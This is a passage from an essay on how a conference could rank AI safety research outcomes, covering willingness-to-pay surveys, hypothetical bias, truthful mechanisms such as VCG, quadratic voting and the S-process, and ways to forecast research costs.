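A survey can cover many different items if everyone values them in the same unit. For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* (2024), Scott Alexander, a blogger who has also evaluated grants, asked readers with experience in AI alignment to value journalists, policy staff, new organisations and other goods. The unit was one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a programme like MATS. Alexander excluded 11 of the 61 people who replied, mostly for failing a question that checked whether they had understood the instructions.

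One of the goods was $1 million for a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. The median answer implied that this was worth eight extra researchers, or $125,000 per researcher. Individual answers varied widely, and Alexander recommended the results only as a very rough starting point. Splitting the respondents by technical or policy experience, or giving more weight to those Alexander trusted most, made little difference.

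Another reader analysed the answers and found that people who favoured one kind of policy work tended to favour the others, with similar patterns for outreach and technical research. This suggests that respondents were expressing real views rather than guessing at random, but it also means that the totals depend on how many people with each view take part. Pomeranz wanted guests with widely different views, but that doesn't determine how many of each to invite.

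The survey's most disputed item was an improvement of 5 percentage points in US AI policy. Going by the median answers, it was worth as much as about 65 extra researchers, 13 technical AI academics, 32.5 good video explainers or $8.1 million for a good grantmaker. One commenter called this far too low, because the US can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. Alexander mostly agreed, but pointed out that the best AI think tanks were asking for $2–5 million and seemed influential, so $8 million might buy such an improvement.

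Another commenter thought the item was badly defined. If it meant making the government 5% more competent at handling extreme risks from AI, the commenter would expect the videos to achieve more, because the government had so little competence to begin with that a 5% increase would be small. The survey had defined the item more carefully, asking respondents to imagine all the policies the US might adopt, ranked from worst to best by their own standards, and to value a shift in the centre of that range from the 50th percentile to the 55th. The commenter agreed that this was clearer but would probably still choose the videos, because the policies at those two points did not seem very different.

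With a clearer definition, the commenters moved from arguing about what 5% meant to disagreeing about how much better a slightly better policy would be. Pomeranz wanted attendees to find the points on which their disagreements depend, and the exchange shows that odd-looking numbers can help with this. But respondents had valued videos and policy only against researchers, and the comparison between the two came from dividing one median by the other. Sempere's results suggest that a direct comparison could have produced a very different figure.

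Comparing a surveyed value with a cost can mislead if the two refer to different things. Alexander had rounded the value of an extra researcher down to $100,000, and a commenter noted that this was still four to five times the cost of adding one person to a MATS cohort. That ratio would overstate what a donor could buy, because the survey asked about a typical graduate and the next person admitted may be less promising. The MATS cost also leaves out earlier training, which other people and institutions had often paid for. Someone who worked with MATS replied that applicants have no single ranking from best to worst, since mentors choose by different standards, so the drop in quality might be small.

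### Stated and actual payments

Attendees at the conference would not have to pay what they bid. Economists have studied hypothetical payments like these because governments want to know how much people value things that have no market price, such as clean rivers. In a contingent valuation survey, respondents state what they would pay for such a thing or vote on a proposal at a given cost. In studies that also collect real payments, people usually pay less than they said they would, a gap that economists call hypothetical bias.

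*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, combined 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35, but the mean was 2.60 because a few ratios were very high, one of them above 25. A later review of 50 papers, *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, found a pooled ratio of 1.79. For consumer goods, which people are used to buying, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019) found a smaller average bias of 21% in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*.

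If attendees overstated every bid by the same factor, the ranking would stay the same, although some outcomes would wrongly appear worth their cost. But the factor may depend on the size of the bid. The model that Murphy and colleagues fitted to their data implied almost no overstatement at $10, a factor of 1.5 at $21.50 and a factor of 2 at $32.50. If bids for research followed this pattern, expensive outcomes such as B would look better than they are. The largest stated value in the data was $301, so the studies can't show what happens when people bid millions of dollars of a foundation's money.

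Asking experts at a conference might make the bias worse. Murphy and colleagues found more overstatement when people answered in group settings such as classrooms, though they could not tell whether the cause was the setting or the students who usually took part. People overstated less when they chose between options than when they named an amount.

*Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) reviewed 131 studies and found that auctions did little to reduce the bias compared with more conventional methods such as a referendum question. It worked better to warn respondents beforehand that people tend to overstate, ask them afterwards how certain they are, or convince them that their answers will affect a real decision. Organisers could use all of these cheaply, but convincing attendees that their answers matter also gives those who hope for funding a reason to exaggerate.

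Many economists prefer to ask each respondent for a yes or no at a single price, but this format requires many respondents. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 120 data sets that used it. In 22% of the comparisons between two prices, support did not fall as the price rose, possibly because too few people had seen each price. The data sets had an average of 71 respondents per price. If 50 attendees each saw one of seven prices for an outcome, only about seven would answer at each price, which is too few to estimate a value for every outcome on a list.

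### Insensitivity to size

People's bids may also respond too little to how much good an outcome would do, which economists call scope insensitivity. Faria Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, surveyed people on what they would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway. In the main analysis, the only statistically significant difference in what people would pay was between a very large spill and a small one.

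Economists disagree about how common the problem is. The usual test is only whether people would pay significantly more for a larger benefit. In *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) found only three studies in which they could judge whether the increase was large enough. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* that the critics had misinterpreted their study. According to an OECD account of the dispute, Jerry Hausman called contingent valuation "hopeless" in 2012 and defended relying on experts instead.

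Experts also have trouble judging the size of an outcome. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested senior staff from 22 US government agencies who used evidence about programmes in their work. Participants read about six hypothetical programmes and named the highest cost at which they would support funding each from their department's budget. Pomeranz would ask attendees almost the same question. The study varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it affected the final goal or only an intermediate step.

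The officials' valuations had an elasticity of 0.33 with respect to impact, meaning that a 1% increase in impact raised the price they named by about 0.33%. If their valuations were proportional to impact, the elasticity would be 1. At 0.33, a programme with ten times the impact gets a price only 2.1 times as high, and one with a hundred times the impact gets a price 4.6 times as high. Members of the public did worse, with an elasticity of 0.21.

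A response this weak could reverse the ranking. Suppose Outcome B is really worth 100 times as much as Outcome C, or $300 million. At a cost of $20 million, it would return $15 of value per dollar and rank first. If attendees value C correctly at $3 million but respond to size as the officials did, they will bid only about $14 million for B. B will then appear to return only $0.70 per dollar and will rank last. Because costs vary much more than bids, the ranking will favour the outcomes that cost least.

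Two simple changes raised the elasticity. It rose by 0.26, to 0.59, when officials saw two similar programmes side by side. A calculator that showed the annual cost per person reached raised it by 0.20, even though it added no new information. In the experiment with the public, using both aids together roughly doubled the effect. The calculator would not have changed officials' answers if the low elasticity only reflected what they wanted, so some of it must come from the difficulty of the task. Some may also reflect officials' wishes, such as getting credit for launching a programme of any size.

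The organisers could copy the side-by-side display by showing all the outcomes on one screen. A calculator would be harder to build, because nobody can count the people that Outcome B would help. Attendees could instead estimate how much each outcome would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, as Sempere did for GovAI, and see how much they had bid per unit of risk reduction. Someone who had bid ten times as much per unit for one outcome as for another would then have to explain the difference or change a bid.

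Officials who named dollar amounts gave values that were too close together, while researchers' values ranged over 40 million to one when they compared items in pairs. The tasks and items were too different to compare these results directly, but how the question is asked may greatly affect how far apart the bids are. Asking experts both ways about a few outcomes would show how much the ranking depends on the method.

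### Learning or conformity

In Sempere's experiment, the researchers' estimates mostly agreed after an hour of discussion. For the Oxford grant, all six final ranges included the values between 48 and 54 points. But one ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and would have overlapped with almost any other range. Another ran from −16 to 54, so that participant thought the grant might have done harm.

Sempere called the agreement a weak but positive sign of accuracy. One reason for optimism is Aumann's agreement theorem, under which perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions can't keep disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge. But real experts often start from different assumptions and may change their estimates for social reasons. Participants may also have deferred to whoever knew most about each grant. That could make the estimates more accurate, but it would leave the group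 with fewer independent opinions than it appeared to have.

The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, partly because other things changed besides the discussion. Participants accidentally gave means before the discussion and medians after it, and these can differ greatly when a few possible results are extremely good. They also switched to dividing points. One participant read the notes instead of attending the discussion. Even the earlier estimates were not fully independent, because everyone had received a briefing by Sempere that included some opinions about the grants. The opening talks at Pomeranz's conference would influence attendees in a similar way.

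Sempere suggested checking the results against estimates from a separate group. The organisers could do this during the event by having attendees write down their bids privately, discuss the outcomes in two separate rooms, and then bid again. Suppose both groups start with an average bid of 1% for Outcome B. If both move to about 3%, they have probably responded to the same arguments, although they could share a mistake. If one group settles on 0.2% and the other on 5%, each group will feel it has reached a consensus, but its figure will mostly reflect who was in the room. The initial bids would also let readers see whether people had moved towards the best-informed attendee or the most famous one.

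## Auctions and votes that reward honest bids

Splitting attendees into separate rooms for discussion can reveal that they are copying one another, but not that someone is exaggerating on purpose. Suppose 50 attendees bid shares of Coefficient's $3 billion budget and the organisers average the bids. An attendee who raises a bid for Outcome B from 1% to 51% adds one percentage point to the average, or $30 million, and loses nothing by doing so.

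Economists have designed auctions and voting rules that make lying a bad strategy. Most work by making people give up something they value, usually money, but Pomeranz's attendees would give up nothing.

### Reasons to misstate a value

Attendees would bid with a funder's money, and many would work on the agendas they were ranking. If B came first, a researcher who hoped to attempt it could gain a salary, staff and reputation. That researcher could make a huge bid for B, but bidding zero for its rivals would also help B and would look less suspicious.

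Making attendees pay with their own money would create the opposite problem, because research results are public goods. Suppose Outcome C costs $500,000 and is worth $20,000 to each of the 50 attendees, or $1 million in total. If the organisers split the cost in proportion to the bids, honest attendees pay $10,000 each. Someone who bids zero saves $10,000 and still benefits from C, since the other bids cover the cost. Economists call this free riding, and if everyone does it, nobody pays for C, even though it is worth twice what it costs.

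Rules that reward honest bids can't correct sincere mistakes or make bidders impartial. Under such a rule, the best bid is what the outcome is worth to the bidder, so a researcher who would get a job from Outcome B should include the value of that job in their bid.

### Auctions for private goods

In 1961 William Vickrey showed that honest bidding is the best strategy in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a month on a computing cluster is worth $50,000 to a research team. Bidding $45,000 wouldn't lower the price, which depends on the other bids, but the team would lose the cluster to a rival who bid $47,000. Bidding $60,000 would change the result only if the highest rival bid was between $50,000 and $60,000, and then the team would pay more than the cluster is worth to it.

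In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure for a single buyer. The buyer names a maximum price, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the maximum, the buyer gets the item at the drawn price. Otherwise there is no sale. As in Vickrey's auction, honesty is best because the buyer's answer affects whether a sale takes place but not the price.

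People don't always see that an honest bid is their best one. In an experiment that Timothy Cason and Charles Plott published in 2014, participants received a card worth $2 in cash and named the lowest price at which they would sell it under a version of the procedure. The best answer was $2, but fewer than a fifth named a price close to that on their first try. Organisers who used such a rule would have to explain it well and let attendees practise.

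Neither procedure works for Outcome C. In a second-price auction, the winner would pay for the common incident-report format and the losers would benefit from it too, so every attendee would prefer to lose. The highest bid would also be only $20,000, while the format costs $500,000. With random prices, attendees would have a reason to bid less, because one who drew a high price could still benefit if somebody else drew a low one. The organisers would also need a seller who could deliver the outcome at the drawn price. A team might reproduce 20 papers under contract for Outcome A, but nobody can promise to make the discovery that Outcome B requires.

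### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule

In the early 1970s Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended Vickrey's idea to decisions that affect a whole group. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, everyone states a value for every option, and the organisers choose the option with the highest total. Each person then pays for the loss that their bid causes to everyone else:

> pᵢ = maxₓ Σ vⱼ(x) − Σ vⱼ(w)

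Here pᵢ is the payment by attendee i, w is the winning option, and vⱼ(x) is the value that attendee j states for option x. Both sums cover every attendee except i. The first is the most the others could have got if i had not taken part, and the second is what they get from w.

In this invented example, three attendees choose one outcome to fund, leaving costs aside. All figures are in millions of dollars.

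| Attendee | Value of A | Value of C | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 18 | 1 |

C wins 18 to 15. Without attendee 1, A would have won 11 to 10, so attendee 1 costs the others $1 million and pays that amount. Attendees 2 and 3 pay nothing, because the options would have tied at 9 without attendee 2, and C would still have won without attendee 3.

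Attendee 3 prefers A and could make it win by 19 to 18 by raising the bid for A from 5 to 9. Attendee 3 would gain 4, because A is worth 5 to this attendee and C is worth 1. But the other two would lose 7, because they value C at 17 and A at only 10. Attendee 3 would have to pay that 7 and would end up 3 worse off than by bidding honestly.

Without payments, the liar keeps the full gain of 4 from the same lie. Attendee 1 could respond by raising the bid for C, and attendee 3 could raise the bid for A again, until the bids no longer reflected what the attendees actually valued.

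In general, attendee i's payoff is i's true value for the winning option, plus the others' stated values for it, minus an amount that i's bid can't affect. If i bids honestly, the organisers choose the option with the highest sum of the first two parts, which is also the best result for i. This holds whatever the others bid.

The organisers can include costs by treating the funder as another bidder, whose value for each option is minus its cost. If A costs $2 million and C costs $0.5 million, the totals become 13 and 17.5. C still wins, and attendee 1 no longer pays anything, because the others would now choose C even without attendee 1's bid. But this method picks the option with the largest gain after costs, while Pomeranz's list would rank outcomes by value per dollar. If the organisers chose by that ratio, the proof would no longer apply.

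### Why VCG would be hard to use

The rule protects against one person lying alone, but not against two who cooperate. Suppose a fourth attendee joins, who values A at $2 million and C at $1 million. C still wins, by $19 million to $17 million. Attendees 3 and 4 then agree to add $10 million each to their bids for A, which wins by $37 million to $19 million. If either had been absent, A would still have won because of the other's inflated bid. Neither changes the result alone, so neither pays anything. Researchers who share an office or an agenda could easily make such a deal.

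The payments also have to leave the group. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that no rule can always choose the option with the highest total value, make honesty each person's best strategy whatever others do, and have the payments add up to zero. In the example, someone outside the group must receive attendee 1's $1 million. Paying it to an AI safety fund would discourage lying less than paying it elsewhere, because the attendees care about AI safety and would feel less of a loss.

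The values in the example are what each person would give up for the outcome, whereas Pomeranz wants opinions on how to spend somebody else's money. Most researchers also could not pay $7 million. A funder could make the payments real by giving each attendee, say, $10 million to direct to AI safety projects and deducting any VCG payments from it. An attendee who exaggerated would then have less to give to other good projects. But with 50 attendees, the funder would have to hand over $500 million, and no attendee could credibly bid more than $10 million, even for an outcome worth far more.

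### Quadratic voting

Without payments, few rules ensure that voters never gain by lying. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite studied voting rules that don't use chance and allow any of three or more options to win. They proved that if voters may have any preferences, the only such rule that never rewards lying is to let one person decide.

Quadratic voting charges voters in credits instead. Casting v votes for an option costs v² credits, so 2 votes cost 4 credits and 10 votes cost 100. The option with the most votes wins.

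The rising price of each extra vote encourages people to show how strongly they feel. Suppose an attendee thinks Outcomes A, B and C are worth 2, 10 and 1 units, and that an extra vote is equally likely to matter for each. If every vote cost one credit, the attendee should spend every credit on B, because a vote there does five times as much good as a vote for A. With quadratic prices, the tenth vote for B costs 19 credits, while the first vote for A costs 1. An attendee with 105 credits does best by casting 2, 10 and 1 votes, which cost 4, 100 and 1 credits.

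Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl proved a related result for yes-or-no decisions in which people buy votes with real money. If voters' values are independent and nobody colludes, the share of the possible benefit lost through wrong decisions shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows. The result gives little guidance for a group of 50, especially one that uses credits. Credits have no other use, so an attendee who thinks all the outcomes are nearly worthless will spend as many as one who thinks they are vital. Attendees who expect B to win easily will also move their votes to closer contests.

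Colluding voters can also cast the same number of votes with fewer credits. One attendee would need 400 credits to cast 20 votes for an outcome, but four allies could cast 5 each for 100 credits in total.

Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives tried quadratic voting in 2019 for a task much like Pomeranz's. Each legislator received 100 tokens to rank more than 100 bills competing for money. Putting all 100 tokens on one bill gave it only 10 votes, so no legislator could do much alone to push a favourite to the top. A bill on equal pay came first with 60 votes.

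### Quadratic funding

Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl adapted the idea to donations in 2018. In quadratic funding, people give their own money to projects, and a sponsor tops up each project according to this formula, where c₁, c₂ and so on are the individual donations:

> Total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + √c₃ + …)²

If one attendee gives $10,000 to a project, the project gets $10,000 and the sponsor adds nothing. If 25 attendees give $400 each, they also donate $10,000 in total, but the project gets (25 × √400)², or $250,000.

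The formula is designed to cancel out free riding. Suppose the square root of one person's donation is a tenth of the sum of the square roots of all donations. An extra dollar from that person then raises the project's funding by about $10, so they will keep giving until the last dollar of funding is worth only 10 cents to them. For a donor whose square root is a fifth of the sum, it will be worth 20 cents. The donors' shares of the sum add up to 1, so together they value the last dollar of funding at $1, and the project gets the right amount of money.

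The proof assumes that donors act independently, that each extra dollar does less good than the one before, and that the sponsor can afford every top-up. Real sponsors usually have a fixed sum and must scale the top-ups down, which brings back some of the free riding. The assumption about extra dollars fails when an outcome is worth little until somebody completes it, so half the money for Outcome B may achieve nothing.

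False names are the best-known problem. A donor who splits $10,000 among 25 invented people collects $240,000 from the sponsor. Conference organisers could check names, but 25 real attendees could still agree to support one another's projects. Attendees would also have to use their own money, because the argument holds only if each dollar could be used for something else.

### Honest rules for dividing a budget

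Under one reading of Pomeranz's question, attendees would state what share of the budget they would set aside for each outcome. Averaging these answers rewards exaggeration. Suppose three attendees are dividing a budget between A and C, and they want A to get 20%, 30% and 60% respectively. The average is about 37%. If the third attendee claims to want 100%, the average rises to 50%, which is closer to the 60% this attendee wants.

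The median, or middle value, is 30% in both cases, so the lie doesn't change the result. But with more outcomes, using medians can leave everything unfunded. If one attendee wants to spend everything on A, another everything on B and the third everything on C, the median for each outcome is zero.

Rupert Freeman, David Pennock, Dominik Peters and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan published a solution in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019). The organisers add artificial answers, called phantoms, and take the median of the real and artificial answers for each outcome. In one version for three attendees, the phantoms are 0, t, 2t and 3t, each capped at 100%. The organisers increase t from zero until the medians add up to 100%. For the three attendees with different favourites, this happens when t is a third, and each outcome gets a third of the money. In the example with two outcomes, A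 gets 33.3% whether or not the third attendee lies.

Freeman and colleagues proved that lying never helps an attendee who wants only to minimise the total gap, in percentage points, between the final budget and the one they prefer. That assumption treats a missing point for B as no worse than a missing point for A. Someone who thinks B is much more important might still gain by lying, and so might a group that coordinates its answers. The method also produces a budget, which doesn't show which outcomes are the best value.

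### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund already turns experts' valuations of AI safety projects into grants. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round in which twelve experts, called recommenders, advised the donor Jaan Tallinn. The S in "S-Process" stands for simulation, because participants can see which grants would result if Tallinn relied more on one recommender or another.

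Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. An algorithm then takes the recommenders in turn, each time giving a little money to the applicant that recommender values most at that point. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders to determine how much money each one directs, and he can adjust the final amounts. A simulated "mean recommender" also directs some money, using an average of everyone's curves in which each person has equal influence.

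The round recommended $34.33 million, well above the fund's estimate of $10–20 million. About 86% of it went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed $2.01 million in its first round, in 2019, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

The S-process removes the simplest reason to exaggerate. The algorithm compares a recommender's values only with one another, so multiplying them all by 1,000 changes nothing. But honesty isn't always the best strategy. In this invented example, two recommenders take turns giving $1 million to teams working on Outcomes A, B and C, until each has given $2 million. The table shows how much each recommender values a team's first and second million.

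| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender 1 | 10, then 4 | 0, then 0 | 6, then 2 |
| Recommender 2 | 9, then 3 | 5, then 4 | 0, then 0 |

If both are honest, Recommender 1 gives the first million to Team A. Recommender 2 would now gain only 3 by giving Team A more, and so chooses Team B. Recommender 1 then chooses Team C, and Recommender 2 gives Team B a second million. These grants are worth 16 by Recommender 1's values.

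Now suppose Recommender 1 pretends that Team A is worthless. Recommender 1 funds Team C first, Recommender 2 pays for Team A, and Recommender 1 can then give Team C a second million. Recommender 1 is free riding with a donor's money by leaving a shared favourite for Recommender 2 to fund. The grants are now worth 18 to Recommender 1, but their value to Recommender 2 has fallen from 18 to 14.

Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-process, described this kind of gaming in an interview with Chen (*Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*). Habryka's remedy is for the funder to move last, after reading the recommenders' reasoning, and to give less money or none to anyone who seems to be gaming the process. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Zvi, 2026), a review of a new platform that uses the same method, argues that people can't game it without being obvious. Zvi, who has been a recommender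 four times, thinks participants can safely be honest. Crude gaming may be obvious, but a low value for Team A could also be a sincere opinion, and a funder would struggle to tell the difference.

The fund's published results are hard to interpret for the same reason. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of the dangers of superhuman AI, received a recommendation of $1.607 million. Three recommenders in a track about freedom supplied $1.561 million, and the six in the main track supplied only $46,000. The main-track recommenders may have thought less of the institute, or the freedom-track recommenders may have funded it first. Two of the six, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, also lead the institute, so they may have recused themselves. The grants therefore don't show how valuable these experts think the institute's work is.

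A single enthusiastic recommender can also get a project funded even if the others think it is harmful, because the algorithm cannot count their objections against it. The objectors can only try to persuade the enthusiast or the funder.

Recommenders also have little time. According to Zvi, those in 2026 had more than 200 applications to consider and were supposed to spend 30 hours in total, or about nine minutes per application. Zvi spent more than 30 hours. Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons, lets evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise. According to Manifund, the platform's first round was expected to distribute about $20 million, with initial funding from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others. Lightcone Commons has since decided the grants.

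Evaluators on the platform earn 2% of the money they direct, so one who directed $5 million would earn $100,000. The fee pays for careful work, but it also gives evaluators a reason to tell funders what they want to hear and to recommend spending when waiting might be better.

Pomeranz's organisers could not just replace applicants with outcomes, because the software requires curves in which each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before. For Outcome B, the last million dollars might be worth far more than the first if it completes the method. To draw a falling curve, attendees would have to estimate how much each extra million adds to the chance of success, so they would be doing part of the forecasters' job as well as their own.

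### Safeguards for a conference

The organisers could easily limit exaggeration by giving each attendee the same budget of credits and pricing votes quadratically. No attendee could then move the result by $30 million with a single number, and few would have a reason to spend all their credits on one outcome. As with pairwise comparisons, the organisers would still need a dollar value for one of the outcomes.

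Before bidding, attendees could disclose who employs them, which outcomes they or their close colleagues might be paid to pursue, and whether they own shares in AI companies. The shares matter for Outcome C, which would require developers to report their incidents in a common format. The list could then show each outcome's result among all attendees and among those with no stake in it. If all attendees together valued B at 1% of the budget, but those with no stake in it valued it at 0.3%, readers would see that B's place on the list depends on the people who would do the work. Those people may also understand B best, so the gap would be a reason to examine their arguments but wouldn't prove that they had lied.

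The organisers could go further and bar attendees from bidding on their own agendas. In the 2021 S-process, recommenders declared their conflicts of interest and the group voted on them. A recommender with a conflict could not fund the applicant, and could join the discussion of that applicant only to answer questions.

This kind of recusal works less well for a ranked list, because an attendee who can't vote for B can still hurt B's rivals by giving them no votes. It can also distort honest votes. The attendee who would have cast 2, 10 and 1 votes for A, B and C has 105 credits. Without B, they would spend all 105 on the other two, casting about 9.2 votes for A and 4.6 for C. B would lose 10 votes, and its rivals would together gain almost 11. The organisers could prevent this by taking away the credits that the attendee would have spent on B, but they would have to guess how many.

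Noga Alon, Felix Fischer and colleagues studied a similar problem in 2011, in which the voters are also the candidates. One of their solutions is to divide people into groups at random and have each group choose only among members of the other groups. Pomeranz's organisers could split the agendas into two halves, have the researchers in each half rank the other half's outcomes, and list the top ten from each. No researcher could then help their own outcome by voting against its rivals. But the organisers would have two rankings instead of one, and if the 15 best outcomes were all in one half, five of them would miss the list.

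Keeping bids secret would make deals harder, because attendees could not prove that they had supported a colleague's outcome as promised. It would also protect researchers who depend on Coefficient's money and want to bid low on something it has backed. The S-process instead relies on the funder seeing everyone's values and looking for gaming. The organisers could combine the two approaches by letting one or two people with no stake in the results inspect the ballots, and publishing only the range of bids for each outcome. Publishing whole ballots would be risky even without names, because in a field this small readers could probably guess who had spent 81 credits on singular learning theory.

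## Forecasting what an outcome will cost

Even if bids are honest, ranking the outcomes also requires an estimate of what each would cost. Pomeranz, posting as bpomo, gave this step one line and did not specify who would do the work, when they would start, or who would pay for failed attempts. Each of these choices can change the estimate severalfold.

### What counts as cost

Suppose three teams each spend $8 million on Outcome B and only one succeeds. The winning team would report a cost of $8 million, but the field spent $24 million. A funder who can't tell in advance which team will succeed has to pay for all three, so the ranking should use the larger figure.

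Failures can make up most of the cost. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a test in which three AI agents wrote 117 research papers for about $1,000, or about $9 each. Only about 12 scored high enough for acceptance at ICLR, a leading AI conference, so each acceptable paper cost about $83. Papers from an earlier system, FARS, cost $104,000 in total, or about $1,040 each, and only one reached the threshold.

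The same work can also have two prices. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a project that used AI to translate research mathematics into a form that computers can check. The researchers paid about $1,200 for subscriptions over six months, but the same usage would have cost $13,681 at the AI company's list prices. A forecast of $5,000 would have been too high for the subscription cost and too low for the list-price cost.

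A definition for Outcome A might read:

> The cost of an outcome is the total that all teams spend on it from 1 January 2027 until one of them achieves it, including spending by teams that fail. The total covers salaries, computing, overheads and the judges' fees, in 2027 dollars. Computing is valued at public list prices and donated time at market wages. The total excludes the cost of work published before 1 January 2027.

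Counting donated time and computing keeps an outcome from looking cheap just because a university or an AI company covered the expense. The forecasters need to know who would do the work, since a company with its own engineers and models might finish sooner than a new nonprofit. They should assume, as the bidders did, that the outcome would not happen otherwise.

### Costs as distributions

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky concluded that focusing on single figures was perhaps the major source of error in forecasting, according to *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017). They recommended using a distribution, which gives the chance of each possible result.

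Suppose Outcome A is equally likely to cost $1 million, $1.5 million or $3.5 million. Its expected (mean) cost is $2 million, as in the earlier table, and its median cost is $1.5 million. A funder who sets aside $2 million has a two-in-three chance of getting A, and one who wants to be certain of getting it needs $3.5 million.

Outcome B needs a different kind of distribution, because nobody knows whether a working method exists. Suppose a team tries one method at a time, at $2 million per try, and each try has a 10% chance of working. The team will need ten tries on average, so the expected cost is the $20 million given earlier. Its chance of success within n tries is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The last column also assumes a 30% chance that no method can work.

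| Budget | Tries | Chance of success if some method can work | Chance of success with a 30% risk that none can |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 1 | 10% | 7% |
| $10 million | 5 | 41% | 29% |
| $20 million | 10 | 65% | 46% |
| $44 million | 22 | 90% | 63% |
| No limit | No limit | 100% | 70% |

With that risk, B has no finite expected cost, because a funder who never gave up might go on paying forever. After 22 failures, the chance that any method can work would fall from 70% to about 19%, and most funders would stop. For outcomes like B, the organisers should ask for the chance of success at several budgets instead of a single expected cost.

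Builders already use distributions in this way. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), about a Canadian dam, compares the final costs of earlier dams with their estimates. If a new dam is as risky as those were, adding 34% to its estimate gives an even chance of staying within budget, and doubling it gives about an 80% chance.

The same report notes that planners often use median costs for a set of projects, expecting savings on some to cover overruns on others. This works poorly when costs are lopsided. Three projects with the same distribution as Outcome A have medians that add up to $4.5 million, but their expected total cost is $6 million. A funder who wants to know how many outcomes a budget will cover should add the means.

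### Scoring and trading the forecasts

A 90% quantile is a figure that the cost has a 90% chance of not exceeding. The organisers can reward honest quantiles with a version of the scoring rule, in which q is the level (here 0.9) and a lower loss is better:

> If the cost is above the forecast: loss = q × (cost − forecast)
>
> If the cost is below the forecast: loss = (1 − q) × (forecast − cost)

Suppose one forecaster gives $20 million as the 90% quantile for an outcome's cost and another gives $10 million. If the outcome costs $22 million, the first loses 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the second loses 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. If it costs $5 million, the first loses 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 and the second loses 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The penalty per dollar is nine times as large for a forecast that is too low as for one that is too high, because the cost should exceed a correct 90% quantile only 10% of the time.

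Forecasters do best by reporting their honest 90% quantile. Suppose a forecaster has forecast $20 million but thinks there is a 30% chance that the cost will exceed it. Raising the forecast to $21 million would improve the score by about 0.9 with a probability of 30% and worsen it by about 0.1 with a probability of 70%. The expected gain of 0.27 is larger than the expected loss of 0.07, so the forecaster should raise the forecast. The expected gain and loss balance only when the chance of exceeding the forecast is 10%, which is the definition of a 90% quantile.

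Scores in dollars would depend mostly on the expensive outcomes. For example, a 10% error on B is $2 million, four times the cost of C. The organisers could instead apply the rule to the logarithm of the cost, so that being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every outcome. Forecasters would still expect their best score by reporting honest quantiles. For an outcome that may never happen, the organisers could use the squared penalty from earlier on questions such as "Will a team achieve B for $20 million or less?"

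Traders could bet on the same quantities. For Outcome A, one contract might pay $1 if the cost is at most $1 million, another if it is at most $2 million and a third if it is at most $4 million. With the distribution above, these contracts should trade at about 33 cents, 67 cents and $1. Another contract could pay 20 cents for each million dollars that A costs, up to $1. It should trade at 40 cents, since the expected cost is $2 million. The exchange would refund all trades if nobody tried to achieve A.

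Such a market would need rules about who may trade, because a team member who had bet that A would cost more than $2 million could win by hiring one more person. A small market might also attract too few traders to give useful prices, while a scoring rule works even with one forecaster.

### Outcomes nobody attempts

If funders follow the list, they will pay only for outcomes near the top, and the organisers will never learn what the rest would have cost. A forecaster who estimates that outcome B will cost $500 million may keep everyone from attempting it, and nobody will find out that $20 million would have been enough.

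Funders are more likely to choose an outcome if its forecast cost is too low, so the outcomes they choose will not be a random sample. Suppose two outcomes would each cost $10 million, and a forecaster is equally likely to say $5 million or $15 million for each, independently. A funder who picks the outcome with the lower forecast will pick one forecast at $5 million three times out of four, so the average forecast for the chosen outcome is $7.5 million. Its actual cost of $10 million is a third higher than that, even though the forecasts for each outcome are right on average.

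Finished projects can also differ from unfinished ones. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. The team completed 50 of the experiments. When delays and costs mounted, they dropped some that were still viable but had barely begun, so that others could finish. The completed experiments alone would therefore give a misleading picture of what it takes to repeat a typical one.

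One remedy is to forecast what research teams would charge. The organisers could invite bids for every outcome and reward forecasters for predicting the lowest credible bid, which would settle the forecasts in weeks. In the cancer project, laboratories took a median of two days to return a quote. But 51 of the 76 experiments that began needed changes to the agreed procedure, so a quote based on the original plan would often have missed some of the work. Teams also have little reason to prepare careful bids unless somebody intends to buy. This remedy would suit Outcome A better than Outcome B, because nobody can promise a discovery.

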